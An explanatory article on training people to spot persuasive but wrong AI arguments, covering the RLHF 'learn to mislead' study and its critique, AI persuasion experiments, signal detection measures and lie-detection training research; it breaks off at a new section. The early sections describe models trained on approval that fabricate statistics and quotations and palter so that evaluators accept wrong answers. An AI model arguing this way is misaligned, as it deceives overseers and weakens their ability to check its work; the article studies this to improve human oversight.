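# Training people to recognize persuasive but wrong AI arguments

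## Why people accept confident wrong answers from AI

Training people to recognize persuasive but wrong AI arguments is one proposed remedy for a weakness in how humans supervise AI systems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give reasons for their answers, and those reasons can sound good even when the answer is wrong. A person, called the overseer, then has to accept or reject the answer. The overseer might be a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis, a programmer reviewing generated code, or a contractor who rates outputs for an AI developer. Often the overseer could not have worked out the answer alone, or not in the time available. Most of the available training methods come from research on lie detection, misinformation and medicine, where people face a somewhat different task.

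An overseer can mistakenly accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Researchers who study automation call it overreliance when people follow AI advice that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Ignoring good advice also does harm, though it rarely leaves such a clear record.

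### The overseer's task

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a reader gets a passage, a question about it, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. The passage is about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 3,700 words. Reading it all would take perhaps a quarter of an hour, but the reader has three minutes to decide which answer is right.

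One question asked whether redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, would (A) promote an overall improvement in publications or (B) increase publishers' funds. The model wrongly answered B. An early version of the model supported this answer with vague remarks about publishers having more money to invest. A version with further training supported it with what looked like quotations, which included named economists and a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. Wen and colleagues class this statistical evidence as fabricated. The reader who judged this argument wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

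A person's approval is a good test of whether an answer is correct when that person can redo the work, as a teacher can with a pupil's long division. Someone who can't redo it has to rely on signs that usually accompany a correct answer, such as fluency, coherence, cited figures and a lack of hedging. These signs are somewhat informative when a person wrote the answer, because people generally struggle to write three confident paragraphs about a text they haven't understood, but language models don't have this difficulty. Ibrahim and colleagues describe users mistaking polished writing for reliability, and note that current models use the same assured prose for invented facts as for real ones.

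### What happened when approval became the target

Most developers train their models on human approval, which makes the problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model to get high scores from it. Correctness affects the ratings only to the extent that raters can detect it. If raters tend to approve of arguments that contain statistics, the training rewards the model for including them.

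Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained two small models, each with about seven billion parameters, one on the reading task and the other on programming problems. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments in the same task and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This approximated human checkers, who in a pilot had mostly written two or three easy tests of their own.

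Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading task. Ten computer science and engineering students checked the programs and had ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. After the training, the models' answers were hardly any more correct, but the evaluators approved them more often and made more mistakes in judging them.

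| Task and source of reward | All errors, before → after | False acceptances, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates are the shares of wrong outputs that people accepted, counted only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Guessing between the two answers would have been wrong half the time, so the readers in the top row did worse than chance with the trained model. They used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the student programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so neither group was putting in less effort. The trained model's code had fewer separate functions and was harder to read, so the students relied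 on running tests. Its faulty programs could pass every test a student wrote, while the earlier model's usually failed the first one.

Researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the original training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passages. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it wouldn't be surprising if it learned to sound convincing instead. When the three researchers gave both the trained model and the reward model the full text, switched to a newer base model and let it reason step by step, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

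Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. They replied in the forum version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that truncation is common in practice and that real raters can't check long documents either.

The critique does substantial damage, but it covers only one of the three setups. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing text problem but kept their other changes, the misleading pattern (reward up, accuracy down) still didn't return, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning may partly explain its absence. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, where they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect, and they didn't repeat the human half of the study. I think the finding that matters for training overseers still stands, namely that careful, paid people accepted wrong answers far more often once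 the arguments for them had improved. Whether standard RLHF by itself produces such arguments is less certain than the paper's title suggests.

Later work is consistent with this but doesn't settle the question. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to over 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more frequent in a test built around a marketplace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged more AI answers to be correct when the answers came with the model's reasoning or an after-the-fact explanation.

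### How persuasive current systems are

The models in the 2024 experiment were weak by present standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest head-to-head comparison of stronger models with skilled people. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid preparation and stood to win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than randomly recruited laypeople.

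AI's advantage seems to lie in volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while human debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight more hours studying the system that beat them. The effects also faded, with a shift of 12.9 points shrinking to 1.9 five to ten months later.

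Hackenburg and colleagues write that training humans does not appear to close the gap, but the humans trained were the persuaders. Nobody trained the audience, so the result doesn't show whether an audience can learn to resist. The persuasion also concerned opinions on public policy, which have no correct answers to check against.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used questions with correct answers, which makes it closer to an overseer's position than experiments that used questions without them. Participants earned money for correct answers in a two-option quiz while a chat partner steered them towards either the right answer or the wrong one. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered them towards the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when the persuaders were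 humans who were also paid for success. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, but accuracy was lower than among people who took the quiz alone.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked whether people learn from experience not to follow an unreliable AI advisor. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an advisor. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a reliable advisor 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, an advisor that had been wrong every time persuaded participants 48% of the time, and one that had been right every time persuaded them 38% of the time, which Jones and colleagues treat as no difference. People who oversee AI mostly lack such feedback too, because their judgement is needed mainly when no one can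 promptly tell them the right answer.

### Whether persuasive arguments are accurate ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study by some of the same researchers, gives reason to doubt that more persuasive arguments tend to be truer. Across 76,977 participants and 19 models, the most persuasive instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. Under that instruction, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 62%. Other changes that raised persuasiveness, including training a reward model to pick the most convincing replies, also lowered accuracy.

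However, false claims don't seem to persuade people because they are false. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, people respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and a model makes more mistakes when it tries to supply a lot of it. This fits the 2026 experiments, in which the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

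Claude was somewhat more persuasive when it was right in the quiz with verifiable answers, where people followed it 88.6% of the time when it steered them toward the correct answer. But many of them would have picked that answer unaided. Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true positions only among participants who were already very confident in their own answer. The evidence suggests that how convincing an AI's argument feels is a poor guide to whether its conclusion is correct, at least for people who can't check it independently.

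### What a person might learn to notice

Proposals to train people against AI persuasion often treat three different skills as one: noticing that a machine wrote a text, that someone is trying to persuade, and that a claim is wrong.

Knowing that an answer came from an AI does not seem to protect people from being persuaded by it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Learning to spot machine-written text is useful to a teacher marking essays or a moderator looking for fake accounts, but it doesn't help an overseer, who already knows the answer came from an AI.

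*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review by Jones and Bergen (2024), distinguishes rational persuasion, which works openly through evidence and sound argument, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Someone who recognizes a manipulative trick has learned something about the argument, but not whether its conclusion is true, because a manipulative argument can support a true conclusion and a respectable-looking one can support a false conclusion. Watching for persuasion in general doesn't help an overseer pick out the wrong answers either, since every answer comes with an argument for it. The quiz takers had been told beforehand that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", yet they still gave the wrong answer nearly half the time when Claude steered them towards it.

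The last of the three, noticing that a claim is wrong, is the overseer's actual job and the hardest to teach. It requires some checking against the facts of the case, such as looking for the quoted figures in the passage or running a test that the program's author is unlikely to have foreseen. But Wen and colleagues found that some arguments defended wrong answers with real quotations from the passage, chosen to mislead, and these caused trouble even for evaluators who tried to verify the evidence. Unaided impressions appear to be of little use. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (0.05, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one).

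If a course reduces false acceptances, the trainees may have become better at discrimination, meaning that they can tell wrong answers from correct ones more reliably. Or they may have become warier of all answers, and so reject more correct ones as well as more wrong ones. An overseer who rejects every answer never makes a false acceptance but is useless. Evaluations of each kind of training should therefore check whether it improves people's judgement or only lowers their trust.

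## Telling better judgement from greater distrust

Signal detection theory can show whether a course has made people better judges or merely more suspicious ones, which a count of false acceptances can't. Psychologists use this statistical method to study decisions under uncertainty, such as whether a faint light appeared on a screen. Applying it to overseers requires measuring the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that they accept.

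### Discrimination and response bias

Suppose each AI answer gives the overseer some impression of how likely it is to be right. Correct answers make a better impression on average, but some wrong answers seem more convincing than some correct ones. On a scale from "surely wrong" to "surely right", the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for correct answers closer to "surely right". The overseer chooses a threshold on this scale and accepts every answer above it.

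Discrimination is the distance between the two curves, and response bias is the position of the threshold. As Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, explain, people can largely choose their threshold, while their ability and the quality of the evidence limit their discrimination. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two formulas estimate both quantities from a person's decisions:

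d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of correct answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. Discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is 0 for someone who accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and about 1 for someone who accepts 69% of the correct answers and 31% of the wrong ones. Response bias, c, is negative for people who tend to accept answers and positive for those who tend to reject them.

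In the quiz experiment with Claude as the chat partner, for example, people followed its right advice 88.6% of the time and its wrong advice 45.7% of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about −0.55, which indicates a clear lean towards acceptance. Some of the d′ reflects what people already knew about the questions rather than skill in judging Claude's arguments.

### A course that only makes people warier

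Suppose a course reduces the share of wrong answers that overseers accept from 60% to 45%. Its organizers could truthfully advertise that it cuts false acceptances by a quarter, but the other figures in this example are less favorable.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 68% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 45% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| c (response bias) | −0.55 | −0.17 |
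| Overall accuracy if 90% of answers are correct | 76% | 67% |
| Overall accuracy if 30% of answers are correct | 52% | 59% |

Before the course, the two z values are 0.84 and 0.25, so d′, the difference between them, is 0.59. Afterwards they are 0.47 and −0.13, and d′ is almost unchanged at 0.60. The trainees raised their threshold for accepting an answer but became no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If the course had reduced false acceptances to 45% while trainees still accepted 80% of the correct answers, d′ would have risen to 0.97.

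Overall accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of the AI's answers that are correct. When 90% are correct, accuracy before the course is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. The course lowers overseers' accuracy by 12 percentage points on correct answers and raises it by 15 points on wrong ones, so it reduces overall accuracy when more than about 56% of the AI's answers are correct and improves it when fewer are.

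This can mislead anyone who tests a course on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. These trainees would improve slightly on such a test, from 60% to 61.5%, but would make more mistakes than before when they went back to work with an AI that is right nine times in ten. Raw accuracy can also hide differences between people. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) notes that a person who believes everything and a person who disbelieves everything can get identical scores.

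### When more distrust is the right response

An overseer should accept an answer if accepting it has a lower expected cost than rejecting it. Let q be the probability that the answer is correct, taking into account both the base rate and whatever the overseer has noticed about this answer. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − q) times the cost of a false acceptance, and the expected cost of rejecting is q times the cost of a false rejection. It follows that the overseer should accept when

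q > cost of a false acceptance ÷ (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

If both errors are equally bad, the overseer should accept anything that is more likely right than wrong. If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm, the answer should be at least 90% likely to be correct. The same rule gives the best value of c:

best c = ln[(share of wrong answers ÷ share of correct answers) × (cost of a false acceptance ÷ cost of a false rejection)] ÷ d′

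Here ln is the natural logarithm. When the costs are equal, this reduces to the formula Maniscalco and colleagues give for maximizing accuracy. They stress that a threshold is optimal only for a particular goal, and that very unequal payoffs can outweigh the base rate.

When 90% of answers are correct and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c for the overseers in the example is about −3.7, which means accepting practically everything. They would then be right 90% of the time, more often than they were before or after the course. They are so weak at telling correct answers from wrong ones that they would be more accurate if they accepted every answer without reading it.

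This can reverse when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, the course leads overseers to reject 108 more correct answers and accept 15 fewer wrong ones. The course is therefore worthwhile if one false acceptance does more than 7.2 times the harm of one false rejection. A hospital might well use it if a false rejection means a cheap second scan and a false acceptance means a missed tumour. It would probably be a waste of time for an editor checking AI-written marketing copy.

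Blanket distrust is sometimes reasonable, but a course may be an expensive way to produce it. An employer could instead tell overseers how often the AI is wrong, or tie their pay to the actual harm each error causes. Telling them may not be enough, since *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* reports that people often make too little use of base rates they have read in a summary. The right amount of distrust also changes whenever a more accurate model replaces the old one. Being better at telling right arguments from wrong ones stays useful however often the AI is wrong, as long as people adjust how readily they accept its arguments.

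### Outcomes that can't settle the question

Many misinformation studies show participants only false items and count lower belief as success. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that researchers should test true items too. Rejecting true information is also harmful, since a person who disbelieves accurate reports that a vaccine works may well come to believe that it doesn't. True news is far more common than false news, so a general rise in scepticism mostly affects belief in true news. A test with only false items also can't distinguish people who are good at spotting falsehoods from people who distrust all news. When Guay and colleagues reanalysed seven studies, they found that some interventions reduced belief in true headlines as much as in false ones.

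Guay and colleagues recommend testing people on a mix of true and false items, with discernment (the difference between the ratings of the two) as the main outcome. They also recommend looking at each kind of item separately to see where any change came from. Discernment gives equal weight to believing a true item and disbelieving a false one, and they ask researchers who prefer other weights to commit to them before the experiment. They accept that some projects may only want to reduce belief in false content, regardless of the effect on belief in true content. Few employers of overseers could adopt that aim, since they use the AI for its correct answers.

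Persuasion studies often measure attitude change instead. Participants state their opinion before and after hearing an argument, and a training method counts as successful if trained people change their opinions less. But a person whose opinion stays the same may have recognized a bad argument or ignored a good one. Policy questions often have no agreed answer that would show which happened. Even with factual questions, the experiment needs some arguments for the right answer, so that researchers can check whether trained people still accept them.

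Questionnaires on trust in AI have a similar weakness, because a lower trust score doesn't show which answers a person would now reject. The score may not even predict behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the AI's output, and note that the two don't rise and fall together in any simple way. People who distrust a system may still accept its answers to save time or effort.

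### Comparing ratings of correct and wrong answers

Even a test with both true and false items can mislead if researchers score it badly. The most common score, which Guay and colleagues describe, is the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false ones. In the worked example, the equivalent difference in acceptance rates grows from 20 percentage points (80% of true items against 60% of false ones) to 23 points (68% against 45%). By this measure the course improved discernment, although d′ stayed the same.

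Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, explain the problem with an example from Higham's career. He had taught in Canada, where the average undergraduate essay got about 70%. When he moved to Britain, he learned that 70% was a first-class mark there, so he re-marked his first batch of essays and lowered the average to around 62%. He had changed how he turned his opinions into marks, though his opinion of the essays was the same. Participants in a training study may also change how they turn opinions into ratings between the first test and the second.

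The three researchers modelled people rating news from 1 to 7 and held d′ at 1 throughout. When the modelled people used the whole scale and had no bias, the gap between mean ratings was 0.997. It rose to 1.184 with stricter standards, and to 2.180 when they had no bias but mostly gave 1s and 7s. A course that merely made people more decisive could therefore double their apparent discernment.

Higham and colleagues prefer a measure based on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw one, a researcher first counts only the top rating as acceptance and calculates what share of the correct answers and what share of the wrong answers received it. The researcher then counts the top two ratings as acceptance, then the top three, and so on. Each step gives a point on a graph, with the share of wrong answers accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers accepted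 on the vertical axis. If a person is guessing, the points lie on the diagonal. The better a person can tell correct answers from wrong ones, the further the curve bows above the diagonal.

The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For the overseers in the worked example, it is about 0.66 both before and after the course. Someone who becomes more distrustful moves down the same curve, while someone who becomes a better judge moves to a higher one. In the three modelled cases, the area varied by only 0.019.

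The ROC method also avoids an assumption behind d′. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, note that d′ is independent of response bias only if the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, moving the threshold alone can change d′. Recording only "accept" or "reject" gives a single point on the curve, which isn't enough to check whether the widths are equal, so it is worth asking overseers for a confidence rating as well. Studies using these methods still disagree. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that two popular anti-misinformation games mainly made people more distrustful, whereas Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, found better discrimination across 33 experiments.

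### Measures of reliance on AI advice

Researchers who study AI advice developed their own measures, which Ibrahim and colleagues review. The simplest is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's, but this includes cases in which the person would have given that answer anyway. The "switch fraction" excludes those cases. People answer before seeing the advice, and researchers count how often they then change their answer to match it. For numerical estimates, the "weight of advice" is how far a person moves toward the AI's figure, as a fraction of the distance between that figure and their first guess. Someone who guesses 40, sees the AI's figure of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5.

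None of these measures reveals much about judgement if researchers average it over good and bad advice. A course could halve the switch fraction by making people stubborn. More informative studies report reliance on correct advice and reliance on wrong advice separately, which lets readers calculate d′ and c directly. Some also measure how often people adopt correct advice and how often they rightly stick with their own answer. Those measures suit a radiologist who has already looked at the scan, but not an overseer who couldn't have produced an answer of their own.

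Other studies measure whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. This matters in practice, but it mixes the person's judgement with the AI's accuracy, so it has the same base-rate problem as overall accuracy. All of these measures also work best when an answer is entirely right or entirely wrong. A long reply from a language model may be partly right and partly wrong, and a user may accept some parts and reject others. Researchers can split replies into separate claims and record whether the user accepts each one, but this makes the task more artificial.

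### Which way untrained people err

Whether a course should make people more or less suspicious depends partly on how suspicious they already are. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 67 experimental articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries judged the accuracy of news. It included only participants who had received no intervention, so the results describe untrained judgement.

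People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. When they erred, they doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay use two imaginary studies to show why both figures are necessary. In one, people accept 50% of true stories and 20% of false ones. In the other, they accept 80% of true stories and 50% of false ones. The gap is 30 points in each, but the first group mostly errs by doubting true stories and the second by believing false ones. Pfänder and Altay could not calculate d′ and c for the full analysis because most of the articles supplied only mean ratings, but the main findings held when they calculated both measures for the studies with raw data.

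The lean towards doubt was strongest for news that went against a participant's politics. Participants rated such stories as less accurate whether true or false, with no clear effect on discernment. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats this "myside bias" as a third factor alongside discrimination and the general threshold. An overseer may similarly be harder on an AI answer that contradicts their first guess.

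Pfänder and Altay conclude that there may be more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from getting them to reject false news. Applying this to AI oversight would be risky, because nearly all the studies took their false stories from fact-checking websites, and such stories may be easier to recognize than a typical falsehood. In three papers that instead collected headlines automatically as they came out, people were worse at telling true from false and were biased towards believing too much rather than too little.

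An overseer's position is more like the one in those three papers, because nobody has picked out the AI's errors in advance. The format also differs from news headlines. The lean towards doubt was stronger when headlines came with a picture, as they do on social media, and people may distrust what they see there. In conversation, people tend to believe what others tell them, and the quiz takers who chatted with Claude also leaned towards acceptance. Overseers may therefore start out too trusting, unlike newsreaders, who start out too doubtful. Finding out requires measuring their d′ and c before any training, on answers from the system they will check and with enough overseers to rule out chance.

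## Teaching the signs of lying

People tend to believe too much of what strangers tell them, as the quiz takers who chatted with Claude did. Psychologists have tried since the early 1980s to train people to catch lies, often with police officers in mind. The speakers in their experiments were human and knew whether they were lying, which limits how much of this training people overseeing AI systems can use.

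### How the courses work

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 30 experiments with similar procedures. The researchers first collected true and false statements. For example, they might ask people to describe an operation that some had undergone and others had made up, or question them about a mock theft that only some had committed. Trainees then learned a list of cues from a handout, a lecture or a video, sometimes with examples, and judged about 20 statements, usually on video. An untrained group judged the same statements for comparison.

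Non-verbal cues are visible, such as fidgeting or looking away. Vocal cues include a higher pitch and hesitation. Verbal content cues concern what the speaker says. Trainers often take these from Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a list of 19 features that should be more common in accounts of real events than in invented ones, such as a logical structure, plenty of detail and remembered conversations. Courses on non-verbal and vocal cues teach signs of lying, whereas most courses on verbal content teach signs of truth, and this difference affects their results.

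### How well people do without training

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports in which 24,483 untrained people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements, each lasting just under a minute. Across the studies, people were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognized 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2 and a slight bias towards believing people. Police officers and others whose work involves catching liars did no better.

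Bond and DePaulo explain the lean toward belief partly by habit. Most statements in daily life are unremarkable, and people accept them without considering whether they might be false. Calling a statement a lie is also a serious accusation. College students who rated 555 words for personality traits rated "liar" lowest. People also imagine that a liar is tormented by guilt, squirms and avoids eye contact. Most real liars feel little guilt about small lies, so they don't fit this picture and others believe them. An honest person who is anxious about being believed may fit it well.

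The groups in these studies seem to have differed more in suspicion than in skill. Those that caught more lies tended to recognize fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). An employer that chose its best lie-catchers by counting the lies they caught would probably choose many of its most suspicious staff.

### What training adds

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, all found that training helps somewhat. Frank and Feeley (2003) covered 11 published studies and found an improvement of 0.41 standard deviations. Driskell (2012) covered 16 published studies and found 0.50. Hauch and colleagues included eight unpublished studies among their 30 and found 0.33, which means the average trainee did better than about 63% of untrained people. They argue that the earlier figures are too high, partly because unpublished studies tend to show smaller effects. When they pooled 13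 studies missing from Driskell's analysis, the effect was only 0.08, which could easily be chance.

In *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, Levine (2018) estimates that teaching people the signs of lying improves their accuracy by four or five percentage points, roughly the difference between judging 11 out of 20 statements correctly and judging 12.

Hauch and colleagues also looked at lies and truths separately. Training improved the recognition of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and the recognition of truths by 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On average, trainees must have become somewhat better at telling lies from truths, because suspicion alone would have made them noticeably worse at recognizing truths. They probably became more suspicious as well, since otherwise they would have improved on both lies and truths.

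Percentages that Levine cites from the earlier research fit this interpretation. With training, people recognized 55% of lies instead of 49%, and 56% of truths instead of 58%. These figures imply that the bias towards belief almost disappeared, and that discrimination improved but remained low, with d′ rising from about 0.18 to 0.28.

The average for truths also combines very different results. Only 11 of the 30 studies reported lies and truths separately. Training significantly improved the recognition of truths in six of them and significantly worsened it in three. The effect depended largely on what the course had told people to look for.

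| Aim of the course | Effect on recognizing lies | Effect on recognizing truths |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting lies (6 studies) | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Spotting truths (4 studies) | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| All 11 studies | 0.42 | 0.06 |

(One study didn't state its aim, and the difference in the column for lies depends on a single unusual experiment.)

Hauch and colleagues warn that the large gain in recognizing truths may come from a greater readiness to believe. They cite an experiment by Masip and colleagues, who taught some people useless signs of lying and others useless signs of truth. The first group became more likely to judge statements as lies, and the second more likely to judge them as true. People seem to take a list of cues as a hint about what they will find.

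The courses on verbal content had the largest effect on overall accuracy, at 0.65. The effect was 0.28 for courses that taught non-verbal cues, vocal cues or both, and 0.34 for combined courses. In a separate analysis, teaching vocal cues alone made almost no difference. Telling trainees whether each verdict was right, without teaching cues, helped only slightly.

A change in response bias can't easily explain the advantage of verbal content. Most of these tests contain as many lies as truths, so people who merely become more trusting recognize more truths but miss about as many additional lies. But the 0.65 figure rests on seven studies, four of them by Siegfried Sporer's research group, and Sporer also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The evidence would be more convincing if most of it came from other laboratories.

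### Suspicion and sham courses

Police training may do more to make people suspicious than these averages suggest. Hauch and colleagues describe a 2002 analysis by Meissner and Kassin, who used signal detection theory. Neither training nor experience in police or social work improved the ability to tell lies from truths, but both made people more likely to call a statement a lie. The analysis included only two studies of training and four of experience, and other researchers have not found this "investigator bias".

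Results for the Reid Technique, which thousands of American law enforcement officers learn each year, are even less consistent. Training in it made people considerably worse at telling lies from truths in one study and much better in another. The first study used interviews about a mock crime and the second used interviews from real theft cases, but this may not explain the difference.

Comparing trained people only with an untrained group also doesn't show whether the content of a course matters, because people who have just taken any course may concentrate harder on the test. Levine and several colleagues therefore compared real training with sham training in a series of experiments in 2005. In the first, one group learned four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, another learned four cues that research had found to be useless, and a third received no training. The group taught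 the useless cues did better than the untrained group, and the group taught the supposedly valid cues did worst.

In the researchers' recordings, three of the four valid cues pointed the wrong way. Speakers showed them more when telling the truth, or less when lying, than the literature predicted. Real training helped only when the cues came from the same recordings that people would judge. Accuracy was then 58%, compared with 50% for untrained people and 56% for people with sham training. Both real and sham training made people call many more statements lies (an increase of 0.81 standard deviations).

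However, sham training doesn't reliably help. Across five studies of sham courses or false feedback, Hauch and colleagues found an average effect of 0.15, which fell to 0.03 without one outlier. *The Missing Link in Training to Detect Deception and its Implications for Justice* (Ryan, Sherretts and colleagues, 2018) also compared training in tested cues, training in stereotypes about liars and no training. The three groups were about equally accurate, although the training was brief and each person judged only eight speakers.

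In *A Test of the Micro-Expressions Training Tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues (2019) tested whether learning to spot micro-expressions helps people detect lies. Micro-expressions are facial expressions that last a fraction of a second, and some psychologists believe they reveal hidden feelings. People who had learned to spot them were no better at telling lies from truths than people who had taken a sham course or no course.

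### Why the gains are small

Courses might achieve little because people rely on the wrong cues and training fails to correct them, or because there are hardly any good cues to learn. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested these explanations with the lens model, a framework for studying judgements that people make from uncertain signs. It breaks accuracy down roughly like this:

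accuracy ≈ (how well the cues predict lying) × (how well the cues predict a person's verdicts) × (how closely the two patterns match)

Each term is a correlation, so it can't exceed 1. If the available cues together predict lying with a correlation of 0.3, for example, even someone who uses them perfectly will reach an accuracy of only 0.3. Teaching people which cues to use can improve only the second and third terms.

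Hartwig and Bond found that the cues people use to judge lying already closely match the cues that distinguish lies from truth. People say they watch the eyes, and in 51 of 58 countries surveyed, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact. Yet eye contact correlated only weakly with people's verdicts (−0.15). They paid more attention to detail, which is a better cue. Liars give somewhat fewer details than truth-tellers (−0.20), and people are more likely to call an account with few details a lie (−0.37). Hartwig and Bond conclude that intuition is better than people's stated beliefs, and that weak cues are the main limit on accuracy.

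Levine's review shows how weak the signs of lying are. Across 32 studies, eye contact differed between liars and truth-tellers by 0.01 standard deviations. Vocal pitch looked like a very strong cue in 1981, with a difference of 2.26, but by 2003 more research had reduced the estimate to 0.21. The number of details, one of the better cues, differed by 0.30.

Individual studies still find strong cues. On average, the cues in a single study can correctly classify about 68% of its statements as lies or truths. Levine thinks this happens because researchers fit their statistics to one set of recordings, and the cues that work there fail or reverse in the next. People also differ far more from each other than their lies differ from their truths. The 2005 recordings had only two speakers, who differed by up to 2.72 standard deviations on a single cue, while the largest difference between lies and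 truths was 0.35. A list of general cues won't help much if a speaker's normal way of talking looks like a sign of lying.

Other researchers blame the courses. Matsumoto (2012) points out that most studies in Frank and Feeley's meta-analysis trained people for less than an hour or taught them to look for behaviours that no evidence links to lying. He cites a later review by O'Sullivan and colleagues that found much larger gains, often with more precise techniques. Humintell, a company that sells lie-detection training, hosts his article on its website. Hauch and colleagues' results support part of his argument. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect, while courses of more than an hour had an effect of 0.49, but only three studies had courses that long.

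Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, has argued that laboratory lies are too trivial to produce the fear and guilt that give liars away. Levine objects that researchers use this argument circularly, treating the absence of cues as proof that the stakes were too low. He also cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond in which cues predicted lying no better when speakers had more at stake. But few experiments put speakers under pressure comparable to a police interview, so Ekman could still be right about serious lies.

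For behaviour and voice, weak cues seem the better explanation. Longer courses can teach people to use these cues more consistently but can't make liars display them. The case for better training is stronger for verbal content because people have more to learn about it.

### Asking questions instead of watching

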